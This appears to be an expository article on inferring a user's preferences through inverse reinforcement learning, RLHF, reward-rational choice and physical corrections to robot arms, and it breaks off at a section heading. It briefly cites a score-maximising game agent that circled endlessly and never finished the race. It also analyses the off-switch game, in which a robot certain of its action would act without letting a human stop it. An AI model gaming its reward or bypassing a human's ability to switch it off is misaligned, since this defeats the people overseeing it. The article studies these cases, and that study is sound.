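# Inferring an individual user's preferences from interaction, correction and physical contact

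## The problem of learning what one person wants

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. A machine that serves one person depends on it because people rarely tell the machine everything that matters to them. The methods developed in robotics and are now also used in assistants built on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table. The arm holds the mug higher above the table than its owner likes, so the owner pushes the arm down by hand. Most robot controllers treat such a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the owner lets go, so the owner has to push again. Losey and colleagues start from the observation that people usually push a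 robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. On that view, the push is evidence about the whole task, and the arm should carry the mug lower for the rest of the way.

The other case is an assistant that drafts emails. Its user deletes the opening pleasantries and a closing paragraph before sending a draft, and does the same the next day. If the assistant ignores these edits, it will keep writing long drafts. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of assistants that adapt to individual users, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count such corrections among the signals an assistant can use to learn about its user.

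In both cases, the machine has to infer what the person cares about, and how much, rather than just copy the correction, and it has to do this well enough to act in situations where nobody has corrected it. The owner who pushed the arm towards one table probably wants the mug kept low over a second table too, and the user who shortened a note to a colleague may also want a shorter note to a supplier.

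### Why nobody can write the preference down beforehand

It can be hard to program the goal directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The rule for success would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that rule should be. A simple approximation often leads to behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the person. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites an artificial player trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

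Even a designer who can list everything that matters still has to decide how to weigh those things against each other. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off the different aims. The same problem arises with the coffee. The owner wants the mug kept low and upright, but few people could say how many degrees of tilt they would accept to have it ten centimetres lower.

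Losey and colleagues note that objectives differ between users, and that one user's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day. A rule that suits one user may therefore be wrong for another.

### Features, weights and the linear reward

A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the sequence of states a machine passes through in a task. For the arm, it is every position between the cabinet and the table, and for the assistant, it is every step between the request and the finished email. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the mug's height above the table or the number of words in a draft. A *reward function* assigns each trajectory a number, which is higher the more the person likes that trajectory. The *weights*, written θ, measure how much the person cares about each feature, and the machine has to infer them.

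The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals. To get each total, the robot measures the feature at every state along the trajectory and adds up the values. In Losey and colleagues' version, each feature lies between 0 and 1 at each state.

Suppose the arm passes through ten states and tracks two features, height above the table (Φ₁) and the mug's tilt from upright (Φ₂). The owner dislikes both, so both weights are negative. The arm can take a high path or a low one that forces the wrist to tip the mug a little more.

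| Path | Total height Φ₁ | Total tilt Φ₂ | Reward if θ = (−1, −2) | Reward if θ = (−0.1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 1 | −10 | −2.8 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | −7 | −4.3 |

An owner with the weights (−1, −2) prefers the low path, while an owner with the weights (−0.1, −2) hardly minds the height and prefers the high one. The features and paths are the same for both people, and only their weights differ.

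The table can also be used to infer the weights from the behaviour. The low path has five fewer units of height than the high path and one more unit of tilt. If the owner deliberately pushes the arm from the high path to the low one, then tilt cannot matter more than five times as much as height. One push thus rules out a range of weights, but many others remain possible because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

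A person can supply evidence about θ in several ways:

- In a *demonstration* the person performs the whole task to show how it should be done. The owner guides the limp arm from cabinet to table, or the user writes an email from scratch.
- In a *comparison* the person says which of two behaviours or answers is better, for example which of two drafts to send.
- In a *correction* the person changes part of what the machine is doing or has produced. The push and the deleted paragraph are both corrections.

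People also give evidence of their preferences without being asked. Someone who switches a robot off in a panic gives strong evidence that they did not want it to do what it was about to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a single formal model can treat all of these acts as roughly rational choices among options.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

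In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour, classically demonstrations by an expert. Control engineers had studied a version of this problem, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended it both for modelling how humans and animals learn and for obtaining a reward function that could be used to train an artificial agent to behave well.

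A machine could instead imitate the expert's actions directly. Ng and Russell chose to infer the reward function because it often describes behaviour much more compactly. A reward such as "low and upright" is short and still applies after someone moves the table, when a long list of what the arm did at each position would be useless.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the coffee example, and gave an algorithm that learns the demonstrated task on that basis. Later researchers allowed for noisy demonstrations instead of assuming that the expert performs perfectly. Standard IRL still works offline, though. The person shows the robot what to do, and the robot computes a reward function before it acts.

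### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. For example, it is hard to show a many-jointed robot with a non-human body how to do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to people's judgements, and then trains a system to score well on that model.

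A forerunner was TAMER, a method from the late 2000s in which a person scored an agent's actions as it acted. Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to much harder tasks in 2017. They hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences about the task, and showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractor picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning rewards to the clips. A larger gap in reward between two clips meant the human was more likely to pick the higher one, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who will win. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the network's current predictions and produced new clips to judge. Most of the original tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of human time, the simulated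 robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function.

Researchers began to apply the method to language models in 2019. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure that became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give answers that score highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small changes in data collection.

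IRL and RLHF both learn a reward function, but Lambert remarks that the RLHF literature seldom mentions IRL, and attributes this to RLHF having developed through engineering. For learning what one person wants, the more important difference is whose reward function each method learns.

### One user and many raters

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), acknowledges that its model follows the preferences of the labelers OpenAI hired, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions and, indirectly, the customers whose requests made up the training data. The person using the model may belong to none of these groups. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that most RLHF methods also assume that all the judgements come from one underlying reward function, so disagreement between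 raters counts as noise.

Fitting a model to the average of raters' preferences does little damage when one answer is plainly right and the other wrong, but it does more when people legitimately differ. If half the raters like three-line emails and half like a full page, the model may write half a page, which nobody prefers. The main argument of *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) is that where preferences form clusters, the average can fall in the empty space between them.

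Learning from one user avoids the averaging, but the evidence is different in kind and much scarcer. Christiano and colleagues asked for several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, while the owner of the arm may push it twice. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes the resulting problem for language models, where a separate reward model for each user overfits that user's few comparisons and a single shared model misses individual preferences. In practice, learning about one person often relies on data about others. The paper's remedy is to train a shared starting point on many users, chosen so that a few comparisons can adapt it to a new user.

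The evidence also arrives while the machine is in use. Earlier robots that learned from corrections improved on their next attempt, but Losey and colleagues wanted the arm to change the rest of its current movement, which leaves little time for computation. An assistant can learn over a longer period. Xu and colleagues distinguish historical data, such as records of past conversations, which is available before a task starts, from interaction data, which the task itself generates. The assistant can learn the user's settled habits from the historical data and what the user wants now from the interaction data, and the two can conflict.

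People are often not trying to teach the system. A contractor who compares clips knows that the answers are a kind of instruction, but a user who cuts a paragraph wants to send an email. An owner who pushes a robot's arm down may accidentally twist the mug it is holding, and a robot that treats the whole push as intended will learn something false about how the owner wants the mug held. Explicit statements of preference are clearer, but Xu and colleagues note that users give few of them, so designers rely on behaviour instead.

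### What people say, do and would endorse

A person's behaviour is only evidence of what they prefer. Gabriel distinguishes several things an artificial agent might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed. These often agree, but an assistant's designers have to decide what it should do when they differ.

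People's instructions can leave out part of what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. The AI predicted 74% of each person's later choices from the past choices alone and 71% from the instructions alone. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The gap is small, and choosing between lotteries is a narrow task. The likely cause of the gap is that people had trouble putting their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI in the participants' position worked about as well as the choices did. For about a quarter of participants,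 their own instructions gave better predictions than their choices. When asked whether the AI given their choices or the one given their instructions should act for them, participants did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

What people do can also mislead. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who infers that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. In the paper's mathematical model of online media, each user has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which decides only when the impulse is absent. Longer sessions would mean happier users only if the impulsive self never acted. When it does act, a platform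 that tries to please its users can make them worse off by giving them more of what they consume. Similarly, a user who cuts every email draft to two lines at the end of a long day may later regret having done so to a letter of condolence.

A machine could aim for what the person would endorse on reflection. Gabriel notes that this would screen out choices that rest on ignorance or poor reasoning, but the machine would have to apply a corrective filter to the behaviour it observes, and it could not learn the right filter from that behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic problem. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is informative about those things but should not be the final target.

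In some cases there may be no settled preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In two sets of human ratings of AI behaviour, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they list signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person actually chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes. By that standard, a user who has shortened drafts to both friends and clients for months gives an assistant much better evidence of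 a preference than one who did so twice on a busy Friday.

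## Treating demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and shutdown as choices

Jeon and colleagues treat pushing a robot's arm, clicking on the better of two drafts and pressing an off switch as choices, though they look like very different kinds of evidence. In each case the person could have acted differently, and the options they passed over are part of the evidence. Jeon and colleagues call such an act a *reward-rational choice*. Often the choice is implicit, because nobody laid out the options for the person.

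### The likelihood and the update

To treat an act as a choice, a designer has to specify a *choice set* and a *grounding function*. The choice set, C, contains the options the designer assumes the person had. The grounding function, ψ, translates each option into the machine behaviour it stands for. This translation is necessary because a reward function only scores trajectories, so the words "avoid the rug" have to be turned into paths that fit them before they can be scored.

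The model then assumes that people pick better options more often, though not always. For a person with weights θ, the probability of picking the option c* is

P(c* | θ) = exp(β · R(ψ(c*); θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c); θ)), summing over every option c in C

The numerator is the exponential of β times the reward of the trajectory that the chosen option stands for. The denominator is the sum of this quantity over all the options, so the probabilities sum to one. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the model uses their average reward. This is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, which psychologists and economists also use to describe human choices.

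The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, a careless person with strong preferences can make the same choices as a careful person with mild ones.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose someone falls short of the best available reward by an average amount ε, where a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. The formula is therefore a sensible default for a designer who knows nothing else about the person's mistakes, but this argument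 is not evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern.

Once the robot has seen the choice, it updates its beliefs about the weights by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c*) = P(c* | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(c* | θ′) · P(θ′), summing over all candidate weights θ′

P(θ) is the probability the robot gave to θ before the act, and P(θ | c*) is the probability afterwards. With many features, there are too many candidate weights to sum over, so practical systems approximate the result or keep only the most likely θ.

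### A worked example: the rug

A person steers a robot across a room with a rug in the middle, and takes it around the rug. The robot considers two hypotheses, that the rug matters to the person and that it does not, and starts by giving them equal odds. Going around takes longer, which costs something if the rug does not matter. With β = 2, the likelihoods are:

| Hypothesis | Score for going over | Score for going around | Chance of going around |
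|---|---|---|---|
| The rug matters | −1 | 0 | 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 |
| The rug does not matter | 0 | −0.5 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.27 |

The probability that the rug matters rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. The detour leaves some doubt because someone who does not care about the rug would still go around it about a quarter of the time. If the person had gone straight over the rug, the probability would have fallen to 0.14. With β = 5 the detour would raise the probability to 0.93, and with β = 0 the probability would stay at 0.5.

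Now suppose a sofa blocks the direct route. The person can only go around, so the choice set has one option and its probability is 1 under both hypotheses. The detour looks the same as before but is no longer evidence for either hypothesis. If the designer leaves the sofa out of the model, the robot will learn something false about the rug.

### What the person could have done instead

The table follows Jeon and colleagues' account of earlier methods.

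| Act | What the person could have done instead | What the act stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picked the other of the two behaviours | The behaviour picked |
| Demonstration | Shown any other trajectory | The trajectory shown |
| Physical correction | Pushed the arm differently | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Let the robot carry on | The path so far, then standing still |
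| Language | Given another instruction | All the trajectories that fit the words, averaged |
| Praise or punishment | Given the other response | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person had expected it to do |
| State a room was left in | Left the room in another state | All the past behaviour that could have led to this state, averaged |

A push changes a robot arm's position at one moment, but the reward function takes a whole trajectory as input. Jeon and colleagues therefore keep the start and end of the planned path fixed and bend the rest smoothly through the new position. The robot then compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced.

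Other researchers define the alternatives to a correction differently, and the definition affects how much the robot can learn. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the person could have replaced the robot's path with any path. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the corrected path only with the robot's original one. Suppose the owner of the coffee-carrying arm pushes the mug down ten centimetres. If the owner could have chosen any path, the new height is probably about right. If the only alternative was the original path, the push shows that lower is better but not how low the mug should go.

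The instructions a person did not give help to explain the one they did. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said "stand still". Those words fit that wish exactly, while the instruction about water also allows many paths the person would not want. The model captures this by comparing the instruction with its alternatives. Praise and punishment also need interpreting, because experiments have found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. Punishment is therefore evidence in favour of the expected behaviour, which the robot may never have seen.

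Jeon and colleagues even treat a designer's hand-written reward function as a choice of the behaviour it produces in the settings where the designer tested it. In other settings, the function is only evidence about what the designer wanted, so the robot should stay uncertain.

People also leave evidence in their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that must cross a room to a purple door. Its user, Alice, forgot to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around this room for some time and the vase is intact, which would be unlikely if she did not care about it. To calculate how unlikely, the robot adds up the probability of every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state:

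P(state | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), summing over every past that ends in this state

In simulation, the robot avoided the vase. In another test, it had no stated task, but it saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and began to harvest apples. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. Shah and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew how its world worked and, in these tests, where Alice had started, though a household robot would rarely know either.

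### Switching the robot off

A person with an off switch chooses between stopping the robot and letting it carry on. Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug. Stopping it scores −0.5 whether or not the rug matters, because the robot never arrives. If the rug matters, carrying on scores −1, so with β = 2 the person presses the switch with probability 0.73. If the rug does not matter, carrying on scores 0 and the probability of a press is 0.27. One press therefore raises the probability that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.73.

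A robot that learns what a person wants from whether they switch it off also has a reason to leave the switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. If the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because a rational human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

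The argument depends on the human's decision reflecting the human's preferences. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. The robot must also be uncertain whether its action is good. If it is certain, and believes the human might stop it by mistake, it does better to act at once. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. In other cases, the robot's decision depends on how uncertain it is and how often the human makes mistakes.

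*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several models of imperfectly rational humans. In each, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. This is a reason for a robot to keep a range of possible weights, because storing only the most likely θ discards its uncertainty.

### How IRL, RLHF and learning from corrections relate

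Inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and learning from corrections can all use the same likelihood, but each sums over a different choice set in the denominator.

In IRL the person could have demonstrated any trajectory. Nobody can list them all, so IRL methods approximate the sum, for example by sampling trajectories. In RLHF, a rater who compares two answers has only two options, and the formula becomes

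P(ξ₁ chosen over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂))))

Christiano and colleagues used this rule for video clips. It needs no large sum, so it is easy to fit a neural network to thousands of comparisons. The choice set for a correction usually contains paths close to the one the robot was already following.

Each kind of act is a choice from a different set of options, so each rules out different reward functions. This is easiest to see when β is very large, because the person then always picks the best option and the robot can discard any weights under which another option would have scored higher. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a goal, where the person may care about going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If the person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, that comparison rules out every reward function that favours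 going on the rug. It gives no evidence about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration also rules out reward functions that penalise reaching the goal, since the person could have gone somewhere else. A correction gives evidence about the rug and the dirt, but none about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

Larian and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible weights remains after each kind of feedback. After five acts of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest region and emergency stops the largest. In their model, a demonstration implies that the path shown is at least as good as every alternative, while each of the other acts supplies a single inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can rank any two paths, including two bad ones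 or two that start in different places, whereas demonstrations only show that the best path from a given start beats the others from there. A stop compares a path with a shortened version of itself, so it gives evidence only about features along that path. Simulations by Jeon and colleagues also found that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

These rankings come from small grid worlds and assume a teacher who never makes a mistake. They can also change with the setting. Larian and colleagues found that in a grid with lava, emergency stops taught more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops happened just before the robot entered the lava, while the two paths in most random pairs crossed the same amount of lava. Still, the ranking for small amounts of feedback is the more relevant one for a machine that learns from one person's few corrections.

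Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some weights undetermined. For example, if every path available to the arm tilts the mug by the same amount, nothing the owner does there will show how much they care about tilt. In the paper's simulations, choosing layouts for what they could reveal led to better behaviour in new layouts than spreading the same number of questions over layouts at random.

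### Combining several signals

If a person gives several kinds of feedback, the robot can multiply their likelihoods:

P(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ | θ) = P(c₁ | θ) · P(c₂ | θ) · … · P(cₙ | θ)

Each act has its own choice set, grounding and β. In the rug example, steering around the rug is 3.28 times as likely if the rug matters as if it does not, and switching the robot off at the edge of the rug is 2.72 times as likely. Starting from even odds, the two acts together raise the odds that the rug matters to about 8.9 to 1, a probability of 0.90.

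Jeon and colleagues use a simulated robot arm to show the benefit of combining types of feedback. The arm has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer first wrote a reward function that worked in two settings. Many other sets of reward weights fitted those settings equally well, but some produced bad paths in two new settings. After the researchers added one improved path and one comparison, every set of weights that still fitted the evidence gave the right path in all four settings.

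Multiplying the likelihoods assumes the acts are independent once θ is known. The assumption fails if the acts share a cause that the model leaves out. For example, someone might keep the robot off the rug twice in one morning because the rug is wet. The robot would then count one temporary reason as two pieces of evidence for a lasting preference.

The assumption also fails when people can choose what kind of feedback to give. Switching a robot off means one thing if that was all the person could do, and another if they could also have corrected its path. Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula:

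P(feedback type i | θ) ∝ exp(β₀ · expected reward from using type i)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β₀ measures how well the person chooses between types of feedback. Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot crossing a grid with lava. In one layout, every possible correction still led through the lava, so the person's best choice was to switch the robot off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, which was evidence that they wanted it to reach the goal.

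Accounting for the meta-choice helped more as β₀ rose. When the simulated person ignored which type of feedback was best, a robot that assumed otherwise drew badly wrong conclusions. Many real users may not know all the ways they can correct a machine, so a designer would need some evidence of how they choose between types of feedback before relying on the meta-choice.

### When the person knows the robot is learning

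So far, the person has done what is best for the task while the robot watched. This can be a poor way to teach, because someone who makes coffee efficiently will not show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's θ, but only the human knows θ. At each step, both see the state of the world and act. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for acting, that gives the highest expected total reward. Both players do better when the human reveals θ and the robot learns it, so teaching and learning emerge without separate rewards. The robot pursues the human's reward without copying the human's desires. If it watches someone make coffee every morning,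 it should learn to make coffee for them without coming to want coffee itself.

In this game, ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not always the human's best strategy. In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human, and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

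Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

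Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. A human who acted alone went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, while a human who was teaching also visited other valuable places, and the robot then performed better on its own. The robot learned best when it assumed an intermediate β. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many weights predicted the same path, so the human's path could not distinguish them.

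Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. An early method had to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible θ. With four actions and ten possible values of θ, that is 4¹⁰, or more than a million rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids enumerating these rules by calculating how the human would respond to each of the robot's plans. Its method also allows for a Boltzmann-rational human. In the solutions it found, the human sometimes took an action that was worse for the task because it was a clearer signal.

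Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study assistance games in which the two players meet many times and the human's preference can change each time. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, so it does not directly apply to ordinary users.

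A designer must still decide whether the robot should assume that people are teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) considers a robot that watches someone walk on the pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A *literal* person only wants to reach their destination, so if the grass is allowed, they are equally likely to use either surface. A *pedagogic* person would walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it is. When the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes they are literal raises its probability that the grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. A robot that assumes they are teaching becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong if the grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

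Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to assume a literal person. Write U(person, robot) for the reward the two earn together. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects teaching)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores the robot. So a robot that wrongly expects a teacher never does better than one that wrongly expects a literal person.

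They then used data from sixty people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Participants who knew that a learner would watch them often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles. Even from these participants, the robot that expected literal behaviour inferred the rewards more accurately, although the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people vary, and the teaching model better described only 70% of those who were asked to teach.

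Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for the opposite assumption. They point out that a literal reading limits what a person can convey. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. The next block for the first shape must go at the side. For the second, an L, it can go at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability b and then sees the person place a block at the side, the probability rises to at most

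2b / (1 + b)

no matter how rational the robot thinks the person is. The grass example has the same limit: with b = 1/2, the formula gives 2/3. If b is below 1/3, the result stays below 1/2 and the robot goes on to build the L. Placing a block on top would only confirm the L, so the person has no way to get the shape they want. A robot that expects teaching avoids this. It reasons that someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the other shape.

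Lazarski and Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning works in tasks where each goal can have its own signal, and test it on the block-building example. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from people, but each robot in their study inferred a reward from a finished demonstration, so the person could not respond to its mistakes. Assuming that a person is teaching therefore seems most useful when they can see what the robot does and learn which signals work. A literal reading is safer for evidence people leave without thinking of the robot, such as the state of a room.

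## Learning from a push on a robot arm

Most robot arms that share a space with people respond to a push with *impedance control*. Hogan (1985), in *Impedance Control*, argued that designers cannot treat an arm as isolated from the objects it handles. Controlling the arm's position or its force is not enough, and they must also control how it moves in response to contact. The usual result is an arm that behaves as if a spring and a damper joined it to its planned path. In their experiments, Losey and colleagues used the rule

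u_r = K(q_r − q) + B(q̇_r − q̇)

u_r is the torque the motors apply, q is the arm's joint positions, q_r is the positions planned for this moment, and the dots mark velocities. The stiffness K sets how hard the arm pulls back towards its path, and B is the damping. In one dimension, if K is 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons holds the mug ten centimetres below its path. Once the owner lets go, the spring term makes the arm lift the mug back up.

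Impedance control makes the arm safer to touch, and the resistance lets the owner feel where the arm is heading. But a push doesn't change the arm's plan, and the same is true of arms that stop on contact or go limp so that a person can guide them. Losey and colleagues point out that the planned path was the best one under some reward function. An arm that returns to that path after a push is therefore acting as if the reward function were right.

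*Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) describes a method in which a push also changes the plan, by bending the part of the path that lies ahead. In experiments, people spent less effort and the movement was better than with impedance control alone. The method did not infer why the person pushed, so the arm could not apply the correction beyond the bent part of the path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the force as evidence about the person's weights, θ. Losey and colleagues extended this work in 2021.

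### The push as an observation

Bajcsy and colleagues begin by defining the ideal response to a push. They describe the situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. It has four main parts:

- The state is the pair (x, θ), where x is the arm's joint positions and velocities. The robot can measure x but not θ.
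- The robot's action is the torque u_r.
- The observation is u_h, the torque that comes from the person's push.
- The reward at each step is θ · φ(x) − λ‖u_h‖², where φ(x) lists the features at that state.

The last term penalizes the person's effort, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The ideal robot therefore does the task the way the person likes while needing as little pushing from them as possible.

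To learn from a push, the robot needs to know how likely that push would be under each candidate θ. Bajcsy and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, with pushes as the options:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

Q is the expected total reward if the arm moves under the combined torque now and acts optimally afterwards. This definition assumes that the person pushes as if the robot will know θ from the next moment on. Treating pushes as disturbances instead means assuming that the probability of each push doesn't depend on θ, so no push can be evidence about θ.

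A robot that could solve the POMDP would respond to pushes optimally. For example, it might try a slightly lower path to see whether the owner lets it. But an exact solution takes far too long to compute for an arm that has to respond within milliseconds or, at most, about a second. For an arm with seven joints, x contains 14 numbers, and θ adds one for each feature. Losey and colleagues note that contemporary solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four numbers in its state.

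### Simplifying the problem

The robot first separates estimation from control by planning as if it will learn θ at the next time step, an approximation called QMDP. This leaves two smaller problems: updating its beliefs about θ after each push, and acting well given its current beliefs. The robot never acts to gather information, because its plan assumes it will soon know θ. It also plans as if nobody will push it again. Losey and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the robot should not rely on a person to move it.

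The robot also keeps only the most probable θ, written θ̂, which takes much less memory and makes planning require much less computation, but discards the robot's uncertainty. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot carrying coffee near a laptop, with a table close by. The user pushes the robot away from the laptop, which also moves the coffee away from the table, so the robot's best estimate is that the user wants it to avoid both. The push is weak evidence about the table, and the user may even want the robot to cross it, but a robot that keeps only θ̂ acts as if both conclusions were certain.

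Finally, the robot plans a path instead of a policy. A policy specifies an action for every state the arm could reach, while a path is just one sequence of states. The robot looks for the path with the highest reward under its current estimate:

ξ_r = the path ξ that maximises θ̂ · Φ(ξ)

The robot then follows this path with impedance control, so the arm still gives way when someone pushes it. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about a movement's timing would need a different way of inferring what the person intended, and perhaps a return to policies.

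### From a force to an intended path

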